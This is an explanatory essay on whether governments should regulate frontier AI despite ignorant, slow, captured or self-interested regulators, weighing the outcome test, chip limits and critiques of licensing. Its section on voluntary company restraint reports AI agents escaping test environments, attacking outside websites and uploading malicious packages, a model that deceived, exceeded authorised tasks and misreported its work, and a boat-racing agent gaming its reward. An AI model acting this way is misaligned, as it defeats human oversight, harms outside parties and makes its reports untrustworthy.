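# Is Government Intervention Against AI Risk Justified If Regulators Are Imperfect?

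## What is being asked, and the terms it is asked in

An ongoing dispute in artificial intelligence (AI) governance, the field that studies how laws and institutions shape AI, is whether governments should act against the dangers of advanced AI even though they may act badly. The dispute mainly concerns frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Intervention means any binding state action on how companies develop AI or how people use it. This includes duties to publish safety information, licences, emergency orders and bans, but not voluntary promises by companies.

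Suppose a government is considering a law that would require companies to get a licence before releasing a frontier model. Its officials know less about the models than the engineers who build them. The law will take two years to write, the companies will lobby over every clause, and the government also wants its own AI industry to beat foreign rivals. Everyone involved expects some of the resulting rules to be bad. Should the government go ahead?

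Some people think the government should require a licence if, flaws included, it would leave the public safer than no licence. Others think an imperfect regulator would add to the danger. Still others would let the government act, but only with limited powers and tools that need less expertise.

### Three decisions in one

The question combines three decisions: whether to intervene, which instrument to use, and how to draft the detailed rules. Brookings' *Why do we have government regulations, and how can we improve them?* describes US policy on acid rain, where these decisions were separate. In 1990 Congress decided to act against the pollution that causes acid rain. For its instrument, it chose a cap on power plants' total emissions, with allowances that the plants could trade. The Environmental Protection Agency then wrote the detailed rules, for example on the monitoring equipment each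 plant had to install.

Much criticism of AI rules is about how they are drafted. Suppose a licensing law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and the legislature picks the wrong figure. That is a reason to change the figure, or to let an agency revise it every year. It is a reason against licensing only if no agency of this kind could keep the figure roughly right, and a reason against acting at all only if every other instrument available to the government would also do worse than doing nothing. Some critics of regulation hold that last view and have arguments for it, but a list of badly drafted rules does not establish it.

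Supporters of intervention can also skip steps, for example by showing that the danger is serious without showing that a licence would reduce it. Whether intervention is justified depends on what the government would actually enact. A government that drafts badly has to compare inaction with the badly drafted version of its best policy instrument.

### Four ways for a regulator to fall short

In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) uses the economist Avinash Dixit's caricature of older policy analysis, in which an "omnipotent, omniscient, and benevolent dictator" makes policy. Real regulators fall short of this ideal in at least four ways, and each causes different problems.

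The most familiar imperfection in regulators is ignorance, which economists call the knowledge problem. The facts a regulator needs are scattered among firms and change quickly, and with a new technology some do not exist yet. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which a state can still steer a technology while its effects are unclear, but finds it hard to change once the effects are clear and the technology is established. Ignorance most weakens instruments that require an official to judge the model itself, such as a licence that depends on a finding of safety. It weakens liability less, because the company chooses its own precautions and pays if they fail, although a court must still work out afterwards what caused the harm.

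A regulator may also understand the problem well but act too late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the European Union (EU) postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems in July 2026 because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. Slowness does more damage to rules that contain fixed numbers and lists than to a standing power that an agency can use the same week. American bank supervisors have this kind of power. Brookings describes their rules as intentionally broad and vague, so that they can respond to risks nobody specified in advance.

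Regulatory capture occurs when a rule or agency is steered towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. It can happen without corruption. Carvão and colleagues list subtler channels, including the industry's greater expertise, officials who move to and from company jobs, and the power to set the agenda. Established companies have a reason to try to capture a licensing system, since they gain from any requirement that newcomers find expensive to meet. A simple tax or a ban with few exceptions leaves companies less to bargain over once it is in force, though they can still lobby the legislature beforehand.

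Finally, the state has aims of its own. An agency could be well informed, prompt and free of industry influence, and still serve a government that wants military advantage, fast growth or closer control of its citizens. This matters most for instruments that give officials command over the technology. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill pending in the United States that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. That power would be useful in an emergency, but a government could also use it against a company it disliked. A duty to publish test results gives a government much less power to abuse.

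Fixing one of these faults can make another worse. Wide discretion makes an agency faster but gives lobbyists and ministers more to influence. Hiring from the companies reduces ignorance but may lead to capture. Errors caused by capture are also probably harder to correct than those caused by ignorance. An ignorant regulator will be too strict in some places and too lax in others, and a later review can catch both. A captured regulator errs mostly in the industry's favour, and the industry will probably influence the review.

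### The harms, and who bears them

Three kinds of harm dominate the debate. Misuse occurs when people deliberately use AI to do damage, for instance to build a weapon or break into computer networks. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Concentration of power means that whoever controls the strongest systems, whether a company, a government or a small group inside either, could escape the checks that normally restrain them.

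American legislators have tried to quantify the danger. A draft bill from June 2026 covered foreseeable risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a model that helps develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducts a cyberattack, or takes harmful autonomous action without meaningful human oversight, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported. This definition includes much of misuse and misalignment. It omits concentration of power, perhaps because that is hard to measure in casualties or property damage.

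The economic case for intervention starts from the idea that these harms are externalities. An externality is a harm to people outside a transaction, so the parties have too little reason to prevent it. Brookings gives the textbook example of a factory that pollutes a river and ruins a fishery downstream. Neither the factory nor its customers pay for the dead fish, so the factory pollutes too much. In principle, the fishery could pay the factory to stop, or the factory could pay the fishery for permission to pollute. Such bargains fail when the harm affects many people, and a catastrophe from AI could affect nearly everyone.

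Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a new model with a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. Six more months of testing would halve that chance and cost the company $5 billion in lost sales. The testing would reduce the world's expected loss by $50 billion (0.5% of $10 trillion). But the company's owners can lose no more than the company is worth, so the testing would reduce their expected loss by only $2.5 billion (0.5% of $500 billion). A company that cares only about its owners' money would therefore release the model now.

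Competition makes the company's choice harder. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model while the company waits, the company loses customers and its delay does little to make the world safer. No developer would want to wait alone, even if every developer would prefer that they all wait.

Companies already have some reason to be careful, because executives do not want to die in a catastrophe either, and courts can make a company pay for part of the harm it does. Useful products also benefit people other than the seller, so delaying them harms other people too. If six months without the model cost users another $15 billion, the testing in the example would still be worth it, because the total cost would be $20 billion and the benefit $50 billion. But if testing lowered the chance of catastrophe by only a tenth of a percentage point, the benefit would fall to $10 billion and the delay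 would be a mistake. Even when there is an externality, how much caution is right depends on probabilities, and the two sides disagree a great deal about those.

Concentration of power fits the model least well. The people who gain power may bear none of the loss and may even profit from it, which makes private incentives worse than in the factory case. The state may also gain power, in which case a strong regulator adds to the risk.

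### Market failure, government failure and nirvana

An externality is one form of market failure, a situation in which private incentives lead to a worse result than could feasibly be achieved. The term "market failure" comes from the economist Francis Bator (Marciano and Medema 2015, *Market Failure in Context*). In 1958 he used it to mean the failure of a more or less idealised system of markets to sustain desirable activities or stop undesirable ones, and he judged what was desirable by the solution to a theoretical problem of maximising welfare. The word "feasibly" is an important later correction, because every real market falls short of a theoretical optimum and would otherwise count as a failure.

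Government failure, the counterpart of market failure, occurs when state action leaves people worse off than they would be under a feasible alternative, including inaction. Ronald Coase complained in 1964 that the economics literature had a category for market failure but none for government failure, and wrote that "we are choosing between social arrangements which are all more or less failures". He wanted economists to study how each arrangement would work in practice. Marciano and Medema note that these arrangements included doing nothing about the supposed market failure.

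Harold Demsetz named the mistake in a 1969 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes at length. In what he called the "nirvana approach", an analyst compares an existing arrangement with an ideal and concludes from any gap that the arrangement is inefficient. Demsetz contrasted this with the comparative institution approach, in which the analyst compares real arrangements with one another. The analyst can still use an ideal as a standard, provided that every option is judged against it. The nirvana fallacy is to reject a real institution because it falls short of an ideal one, without comparing it with the real alternatives.

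Demsetz thought the nirvana approach invited three further errors. The first is assuming, without checking, that the grass is greener under the other arrangement. The second is expecting a free lunch, as if the remedy required giving up nothing. The third is supposing that people could be different, and so relying on a policy that works only if self-interest disappears.

Supporters of intervention make a mistake when they go straight from "the companies' incentives are bad" to "the state should take charge". In an erratum to their article on government failure, Keech and Munger (2015) repeat a story often credited to the economist Gordon Tullock. A Roman emperor judging a singing contest hears the first singer and gives the prize to the second without hearing her, because he assumes she cannot be worse, though she may be much worse.

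An opponent of regulation makes the same mistake by listing the regulator's faults and then choosing the market without examining its faults. Opponents can also make each of Demsetz's errors, by assuming that insurers will somehow price a catastrophe no insurer could pay for, that competition will deliver safety without trade-offs, or that executives in a race will hold back out of conscience. Keech and Munger (2015), in *The anatomy of government failure*, argue that many so-called market failures are really government failures, because governments define the institutions in which markets succeed or fail. They mean this as a criticism of the state, but it also implies that leaving AI alone is a choice to rely on existing law, including any limits that law places on liability.

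Some definitions of government failure still judge regulation partly against an ideal. Carvão and colleagues count a regulation as a failure if it does net social harm, but also if it misses its stated objectives. Brookings' *Government Failure vs Market Failure* would question an intervention that lowers welfare, but also one that leaves resources far from an efficiency benchmark. A rule could miss its objectives or fall short of the benchmark and still be better than any available alternative.

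### The outcome test

Under the outcome test, an intervention is justified if its expected results are better than those of the feasible alternatives, however skilled the regulator is. L₀ is the expected loss if the government takes no new action. Lᵢ is the expected loss under instrument i, as this particular government would draft and enforce it. Lᵢ has to include the cost of compliance, the benefits people forgo and any new danger the rule creates. The government should act if any instrument has an Lᵢ below L₀, and should choose the one with the lowest Lᵢ.

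Suppose L₀ is 100, an ideal regulator would bring the loss down to 40, and the actual one would bring it down to 80. Under the outcome test, the government should act. The gap between 80 and 40 is a reason to train better officials, but it doesn't affect whether to intervene. If the actual regulator would instead raise the loss to 120, the government should stay out. Skill therefore matters a good deal under the test, because it helps determine Lᵢ, but there is no minimum level of skill that a government must reach before it may do anything.

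Williamson's criterion of remediableness, from economics, is close to the outcome test. It counts an existing arrangement as efficient unless someone can describe a better feasible one and put it in place with an expected gain after the costs of the change. Williamson applies it to both public and private bodies. Unlike the outcome test, it presumes in favour of the existing arrangement and puts the burden of proof on the reformer. When nobody can estimate the probabilities well, the burden of proof may decide the case, and much of the dispute over AI is about who should bear it.

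"Expected" means that the test judges a decision by what the government could reasonably foresee, with each possible result weighted by its probability, and not by what happens afterwards. A rule that removes a 1% chance of disaster may be well worth having, even though in 99 cases out of 100 no disaster would have happened anyway and the rule will look wasteful. Similarly, a decade without rules or a catastrophe is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Someone who thinks the yearly chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1% should, after ten years without one, move only from 50–50 to about 52–48 in favour of the lower figure.

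Within a few years of adopting a rule, a government can learn from compliance costs, missed deadlines and reported incidents which of its estimates were wrong. This gives it a basis for amending or repealing the rule. These results provide much less evidence about the kind of disaster that was the main reason for the rule, because such disasters are rare.

### Where binding rules stand

As of December 2026, the United States has no federal statute on frontier model safety, but California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares these state laws. In the EU, duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine those providers since August 2026. Legal 500 gives December 2027 and August 2028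 as the new start dates for the rules on high-risk systems. Since 2023, China has required providers of public generative AI services that can influence public opinion to undergo security assessments and file their algorithms with regulators.

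## The case for acting even if regulators are poor

Supporters of intervention do not have to believe that governments regulate well. Their strongest argument assumes that a government will draft its rules badly:

1. If companies keep developing frontier models without new binding rules, there is a large risk of catastrophe.
2. Companies cannot remove that risk on their own.
3. At least one intervention open to the government would lower expected harm, after counting its costs, even if the government drafted it badly.
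4. So the government should act, and the poor quality of its drafting does not settle the matter.

Under the outcome test, the conclusion follows from the third premise. The first two show only how much there is to gain.

Supporters have suggested three ways a poor rule might help. Its cost and paperwork might slow companies down. It might set a limit so blunt that officials need little expertise to apply it. Or the prospect of state action might change how companies behave before any rule takes effect.

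### The danger and what companies can do about it

Some people who build frontier AI models think the risk is large. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both it and OpenAI, the two companies with the most capable AI systems, of gambling with people's lives. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) quotes his worry that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision) could take over the entire internet. He was extrapolating from a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code.

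The incident is good evidence that agents can escape a developer's control and attack outsiders, but both it and executives' guesses are much weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, but The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that some people have dismissed such warnings as marketing. The argument still holds with a much lower figure. In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to test its model for six more months, a 1% chance of catastrophe was enough to justify the delay.

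*AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (2023), an online essay, argues that a careful company couldn't remove the risk by itself, because building a safe AI does not stop someone else from building a dangerous one. Even if one company learned how to make its models reliably do what people intend, careless or malicious groups could still run equally powerful models without the same precautions. Preventing that would require some limit on their access to such models.

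One commenter on the essay replied that the first company with a safe and very capable AI could grow so fast that latecomers would never threaten it. It could also use the AI to protect everyone else, for example by detecting biological weapons and finding flaws in software before attackers did. This might work against dangerous latecomers, but not if the careless company got there first. The approach would also give one company more power than any company has ever had.

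### Delay through cost and paperwork

*The Regulatory Option* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends bad regulation as a way to slow AI down. People who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it down, according to AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. The LessWrong post starts from the view that research on making AI safe has failed and that humanity's chance of survival is close to zero, so the remaining hope is to buy time. It proposes an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, which decides which medicines companies may sell in the US. The post accepts the common complaint that regulators rarely achieve their stated goals, but argues that they are very good at slowing an industry down, which is the goal in this case.

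Suppose an AI agency makes Google DeepMind fill in long forms about how its next project will affect jobs, and the courts make OpenAI liable for discrimination by its models. Neither measure is about extinction, but both take up the time of people who would otherwise be making models more capable. In most industries, vague wording, favours to special interests and arbitrary powers do damage because they suppress useful activity. According to the post, all three would help here by slowing AI development, so almost any draft of the law would serve its purpose. The law would also be easier to pass, because its sponsors could accept whatever clauses politicians wanted without worrying about the industry's output.

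Officials in such an agency might be unable to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. The post answers that regulators and compliance departments would sooner block all research than let dangerous research through. Its guess, for which it gives no data, is that in at least 5% of possible worlds with intrusive agencies, the bureaucracy would indefinitely halt progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. American nuclear power is a partial precedent. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* recounts how the regulator kept adding requirements until new plants became uneconomical.

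The argument relies heavily on the assumption that humanity is almost certain to die. If that is true, a clumsy law can hardly make things worse, and any chance that it helps is worth taking. Someone who thinks humanity has a 90% chance of surviving has far more to lose. The law would delay useful products and might also make survival less likely.

Commenters under the post described two ways regulation could do harm. One is regulatory capture, which could give the largest developers official backing for their models and slow down their competitors. The other is obstruction of safety research. One commenter imagined a law that exempts such research, but courts read the exemption so narrowly that the rules cover almost anything a small non-profit does with a computer. DeepMind, meanwhile, pays for compliance and carries on almost as before, so the law mainly slows down the safety researchers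 it was meant to exempt.

Another commenter thought that even a captured approval process would be better than none, because any model the agency wrongly approved would have gone ahead without the agency too. This holds only if companies keep checking their own models as carefully as before, which the commenter expected. If they relied on the agency's approval instead, the agency would make things worse.

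Large developers can also afford extensive paperwork. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an outside evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A bill of $200 million a year would bankrupt most start-ups, but a company that takes it on voluntarily is unlikely to stop work because of paperwork. Companies can probably have their own models draft much of it, which was hardly possible in 2022. A rule meant to slow the leading developers would have to limit something they are short of, such as time before a release or access to chips.

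A country that obstructs its own AI industry may also let another country take the lead. The post replies that a few extra years would be well worth having if the alternative is extinction, and that governments tend to copy each other's regulations. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) goes further. It rejects the idea that a country becomes more secure by dismantling safety oversight to win a race, and argues that the national security problems of AI call for stronger rules. These replies make unilateral delay easier to defend, but whether it lowers the risk at all depends on what people do with the extra time.

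### An international limit on chips

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence (AI far smarter than any human) for more than two decades, wants a law that would require much less judgement from officials. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) makes the case for it. He published the essay in April, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He wrote it partly to explain why private violence could not stop AI but a law could.

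Yudkowsky argues that engineers usually get a complicated machine to work through trial and error, but that if they fail to control a superintelligence, there may be nobody left to try again. Developers create an AI model by letting a program adjust hundreds of billions of numbers whose meaning nobody understands, so control methods that work on today's models may fail on a superintelligence. Nobody knows how much more capable models can become before those methods fail, so Yudkowsky wants the law to stop further increases in capability well short of the danger. States would gather the specialised chips that companies use to train and run large models into a limited number of data centres, and allow their use only under international supervision.

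Amodei proposed a more demanding role for regulators in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, outside experts would test frontier models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control, and a government agency could block any model that posed an unacceptable risk. The rules would use simple thresholds, covering developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. But agency staff would still have to understand the test results and decide which risks are unacceptable, whereas chip inspectors mainly have to count chips and find out who has them.

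Yudkowsky insists that the ban must be worldwide, because a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people in every other country. When the sponsors of a proposed national ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, he told them that an AI in a foreign data centre could take someone's job or kill them just as easily. The sponsors later added a clause against exporting chips to countries without similar rules.

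He also thinks that stopping one company achieves very little. If Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, tried to close the lab, Google would fire and replace him. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would go to other companies. If a government ruined one developer, the others would buy the chips it no longer wanted, since Nvidia, the leading chipmaker, can already sell everything it makes. In his view, closing 5% of AI research would leave humanity "100% dead after slightly more time" rather than save 5% of people.

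A commenter objected that "slightly more time" may be worth having. If Google were ahead, closing its lab might give governments months to agree on a global law, or researchers months to find a way to make AI safe. Local laws could also add up and make it easier for other countries to follow.

Yudkowsky's own reasoning suggests that one large country acting alone could help somewhat. If chips are the main limit on AI progress, closing one company mostly moves chips to its competitors. A large country that took chips out of use and stopped exporting them would reduce the number available worldwide. This would probably delay AI progress more than closing one company would, even without a universal ban.

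Yudkowsky accepts that a ban on unsupervised chips takes little skill to write but a great deal to enforce in every country. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have the treaty's members demand that it shut down, and destroy it with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed. They would have to make this threat clear in advance so that nobody misjudged it. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons despite their hostility and without a world dictatorship. Another commenter doubted the comparison because AI has an enormous commercial value that nuclear weapons lack, which would tempt more governments and companies to cheat.

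Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre that is training a more powerful model looks just like one that is answering users' questions. Supervised sites would partly solve this by putting inspectors inside the building. But the inspectors would then have to decide which computations to allow, which would require some of the expertise that a simple ban was supposed to make unnecessary.

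### What companies do without binding orders

The prospect of a law can change how companies behave before any law passes. A company that expects harsh legislation after the next accident has a reason to prevent that accident. It may also adopt precautions voluntarily in the hope that legislators will then leave it alone. In either case, the quality of the eventual law matters less than how likely the company thinks state action is.

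Companies restrained themselves several times in 2026 without a government order. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It went beyond the tasks that users had authorised and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had not quite met the company's standard. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

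The Business Times reported that Anthropic had restricted the release of its Mythos model earlier in the year because of the cybersecurity threats it posed. In September, Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes a later post in which Amodei put the delay in starting to train Anthropic's next model at six weeks or more. The delay was meant to improve the model's security and its alignment, meaning how well its aims match what people intend.

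Other events show the limits of this restraint. On 23 July Anthropic began reviewing the records of its cybersecurity tests and found that its models might have reached the open internet. It stopped all such tests the same day, but the earliest incidents dated from April. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

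Anthropic then built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a human, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In October, Anthropic reported more unintended actions by its models on real websites.

OpenAI had similar trouble. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to be offline got around its restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but training continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most powerful models until it had added precautions. No regulator had required this costly step. However, NPR reported that independent researchers had found that OpenAI knew of other, earlier cases of agents escaping its control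 and had kept quiet about them.

Shelving a release does little to prevent incidents of this kind, because most happened while the companies were still testing or training the models. Astra's faults would also have made it a worse product, since customers do not want an assistant that misreports its own work. So OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back, which makes the decision weaker evidence of what the company would give up purely for public safety.

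The prospect of state action may have contributed to this. Coxon's accusations drew responses from lawmakers in both American parties, so the companies had reason to expect new laws. But they also had reputations to protect, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public.

Competition for staff can have a similar effect. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in those practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi accepts that this happens but thinks Anthropic also pushes its rivals to race by competing at the frontier to set an example.

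The timing doesn't support the theory much either. President Trump called the fear of AI a hoax within three days of Amodei's September call for a slowdown, according to The New Indian Express. If companies were mainly afraid of federal rules, this should have reassured them, yet OpenAI shelved Astra about two weeks later. Companies may still have worried about Congress, the states or the EU. The evidence shows that companies sometimes accept costs for safety, but not how much of this is because they expect regulation.

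The AI companies' own leaders don't think voluntary restraint is enough, although the government would have less to add if companies slowed down whenever their models misbehaved. On 12 September, the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). But Amodei argued the same day that regulation works best because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". AFP reported that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition asking the US government to help set the pace. Competition authorities also might not allow rivals to agree to develop their products more slowly.

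### Why competence still matters

The outcome test requires predicting what a rule will do, and the regulator's record is some of the best evidence for that prediction. Suppose a licensing scheme would remove 10 units of expected harm if the agency ran it well and add 10 if the agency ran it badly. With a 70% chance that the agency runs it well, the scheme would remove 4 units on average and would be worth having. Now suppose the agency turns out to have botched several similar schemes, which lowers the chance to 40%. The scheme would then add 2 units of harm on average, and the government should drop it or give it to someone else.

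A greater danger from AI doesn't remove the problem of incompetent regulators. When a catastrophe is likely, compliance costs are small by comparison, so almost any rule that makes the catastrophe less likely is worth adopting. But a rule that makes it more likely also does more harm than it would if the danger were smaller. Whether a rule raises or lowers the danger therefore matters most, and an incompetent regulator may get that wrong.

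Poor drafting is also only one kind of incompetence. Delay through paperwork requires officials who will hold up the largest developers and leave safety research alone. A ban on unsupervised chips takes little drafting skill but depends heavily on inspectors, intelligence services and diplomats. The threat of regulation works only if companies believe the government will carry it out, and they will worry less about a government known for failing to enforce its laws. A government can be bad at drafting and still good at enforcement. The US Congress, for example, could write a muddled statute about chips that capable intelligence agencies then helped to enforce. Still, poor drafting is probably some evidence that a government will be bad at enforcement too.

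Yudkowsky's argument does not easily extend to other kinds of regulation. He thinks anything short of a universal ban changes the outcome very little, whether it is a national licensing system, a disclosure law or an obstructive agency in one country. Enforcement skill matters even more in his view than in most others, because a ban that missed one large data centre could fail completely.

If Yudkowsky is wrong and partial measures lower the risk, their supporters need separate evidence that each measure would work under the government that would run it. Even the commenter who defended local efforts against Yudkowsky's criticism did not defend those that hinder global agreements. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky could therefore vote against a national licensing bill, for instance because it would use up political support that a treaty needs.

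## The case that regulation would make AI more dangerous

Supporters of intervention think that even a clumsy government could lower the danger from AI, for example by slowing companies down. Critics reply that it could also raise the danger. An intervention backfires when it increases the risk it was meant to reduce. A law that costs companies $1 billion and prevents nothing is a bad law, but it hasn't backfired in this sense, because the chance of catastrophe is unchanged. To show that regulation is dangerous, critics have to explain how a rule would lead to a worse outcome than having no rule.

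People who argue that regulation would make AI more dangerous also have to show which rules their argument applies to, because an argument against licensing does not by itself count against disclosure duties, liability or chip limits.

### Safety staff doing the wrong work

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, contains four very short stories about regulation going wrong. 1a3orn does not expect all of them to come true, and some exclude each other, but 1a3orn strongly expects more than one of the underlying patterns to appear if heavy regulation passes.

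In one story, Alice works on the safety team of a company that needs a federal agency's approval before it can launch a model. The model is slightly worse than its predecessor at recognising faces, particularly faces with tattoos or heavy piercings, and this breaks the law's equity clauses. Alice thinks the fault hardly matters, but she worries about the model's other capabilities, which nobody has fully explored. The model has passed the standard safety checks, but Congress approved the regulations before a recent technical advance. Her manager tells her to work only on the agency's complaint or lose her job.

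A law like this lists the hazards that legislators knew about when they wrote it. The company must deal with these before it can sell its model, but it has no deadline for finding unknown hazards. If the same few people do both jobs, the listed hazards take time away from the search. Suppose ten researchers are looking for unknown hazards and a new law requires six of them to work on listed ones instead. Unless the company hires more people, the law makes the model safer only if the listed hazards matter more than whatever those six would have found. 1a3orn doubts that legislators would list the right hazards, because there are nearly as many theories of AI safety as people working on it.

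Large developers can hire compliance staff, though, and much of the paperwork doesn't need a safety researcher. The law also may not be to blame in the story. Alice had already spent two months on her worry and a colleague had spent one, neither had found anything, and her manager's boss was losing patience. Without the agency, the company might have moved her to more profitable work instead. The objection is strongest against approvals that depend on a fixed checklist. A duty to report incidents takes little of a researcher's time, and a limit on chips takes almost none.

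*Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, another online post, predicts that companies would present a more dangerous model as a slight improvement on an old one to avoid the cost of certifying it again. The post compares this to the 737 MAX, which Boeing presented as a version of an older aircraft and which crashed twice within five months. Without a certification rule, a company would not have this reason to disguise a new model, so outsiders might know more about it.

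A commenter replied that regulators had plainly handled the 737 MAX badly, but air travel is heavily regulated and extremely safe overall. An AI regulator could also make the disguise less useful by requiring tests at fixed intervals, whatever the company calls its model.

### Approvals for familiar applicants

In another of 1a3orn's stories, Brian wants to run a harmless experiment in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. The agency that controls access to computing power has turned him down again without explanation. But it approves huge requests from the leading AI developers and from defence companies such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. His colleague Barbara thinks officials see those companies as national assets, have dealt with them for years, and wrote the rules with such requests in mind.

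Officials who cannot judge a project directly will probably rely on familiar signs, such as a well-known applicant or a proposal like one they approved before. Large companies can provide these more easily than a small group with an unusual idea. If small groups do much of the important safety research, requiring approval slows that research while models become more capable at almost the same speed as before. This can happen without lobbying, although lobbying would make it worse.

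Barbara explains that the agency came from a coalition whose members wanted incompatible things, so nobody should expect it to consistently try to reduce extinction risk. As a real example, 1a3orn cites the main US law on environmental reviews, whose exemptions in practice speed up oil and gas projects but not many similar renewable energy projects.

The story depends on an agency that chooses between applicants. If a rule covered only the very largest training runs, most interpretability experiments would not need permission. The objection is therefore serious for case-by-case rationing of computing power, but it has little bearing on a disclosure law or a ban that treats everyone alike.

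### What officials cannot know

The knowledge problem is a more general reason to expect bad rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies to AI an argument the economist Friedrich Hayek first made in 1937. To write the best possible rules for self-driving cars, legislators would need technical facts about sensors and software, which they could in principle collect. They would also need to know how people in different places drive, how much risk each person would accept for convenience, and how local roads and weather affect the cars.

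Some of this knowledge does not exist until somebody has to make a choice, so better data and better AI could not supply it beforehand. Dickinson, who had recently bought a house, says nobody could have known how much fire insurance was right for it until it was time to decide.

Even technical facts can be hard to establish. Researchers still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good or bad for people, after at least a century of interest in the question. Dickinson questions whether legislators can write wise laws about generative AI, a much newer subject. Legislators who act anyway write a guess into law and punish anyone who departs from it.

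Dickinson mostly worries about lost innovation, but ignorance can also create danger. Officials at the US Food and Drug Administration get the blame if they approve a drug that hurts people. If they delay a lifesaving drug, few people notice, because nobody can identify the patients it would have saved. An AI agency with the same incentives might hold back a model that could find flaws in hospital software before attackers did.

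The knowledge problem is less severe for catastrophic risks than for everyday trade-offs. A government doesn't need to know how much each citizen values convenience to decide that companies should not sell help with making a pandemic virus. It does need to know which models can give such help, which is difficult, but often the developers don't know either.

Hayek thought markets work despite scattered knowledge because prices reflect it. But prices do not reflect externalities, so relying on companies solves the knowledge problem for the features customers want, not for catastrophic risk. Dickinson argues mainly that lawmakers lack the information to write optimal rules, but under the outcome test a rule only has to be better than the alternatives.

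Dickinson favours governing AI through general law, such as the law of negligence and fraud, which judges can apply to new facts as they arise. When a chatbot defames someone or a car crashes, this may well work better than a special statute. General law works badly for a catastrophe, because the court would act after the harm and no company could pay for it. The knowledge problem is a good argument against detailed technical standards, but a weaker one against rules that make companies reveal what they know.

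### Rules that come apart from their purpose

Most rules use something easy to observe as a proxy for what legislators care about. A 55-mile-per-hour speed limit, for instance, is a proxy for safe driving. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (Winter and Bullock, 2024) calls it "misspecification" when such a proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose, an idea taken from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming it would try to win the race. Instead, it circled to collect the same points repeatedly, crashed into other boats, sometimes caught fire, and never finished.

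Rules can cover too much. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, but its definition included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, so the legislature had to repeal and replace the law. Rules can also cover too little. A 1992 US law imposed royalties on equipment for making digital copies of music. Congress expected people to use digital audio tape and left computer hard drives out of the definition, and the law was obsolete in less than six years. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court found that the law did not apply because the player copied its music from a hard drive.

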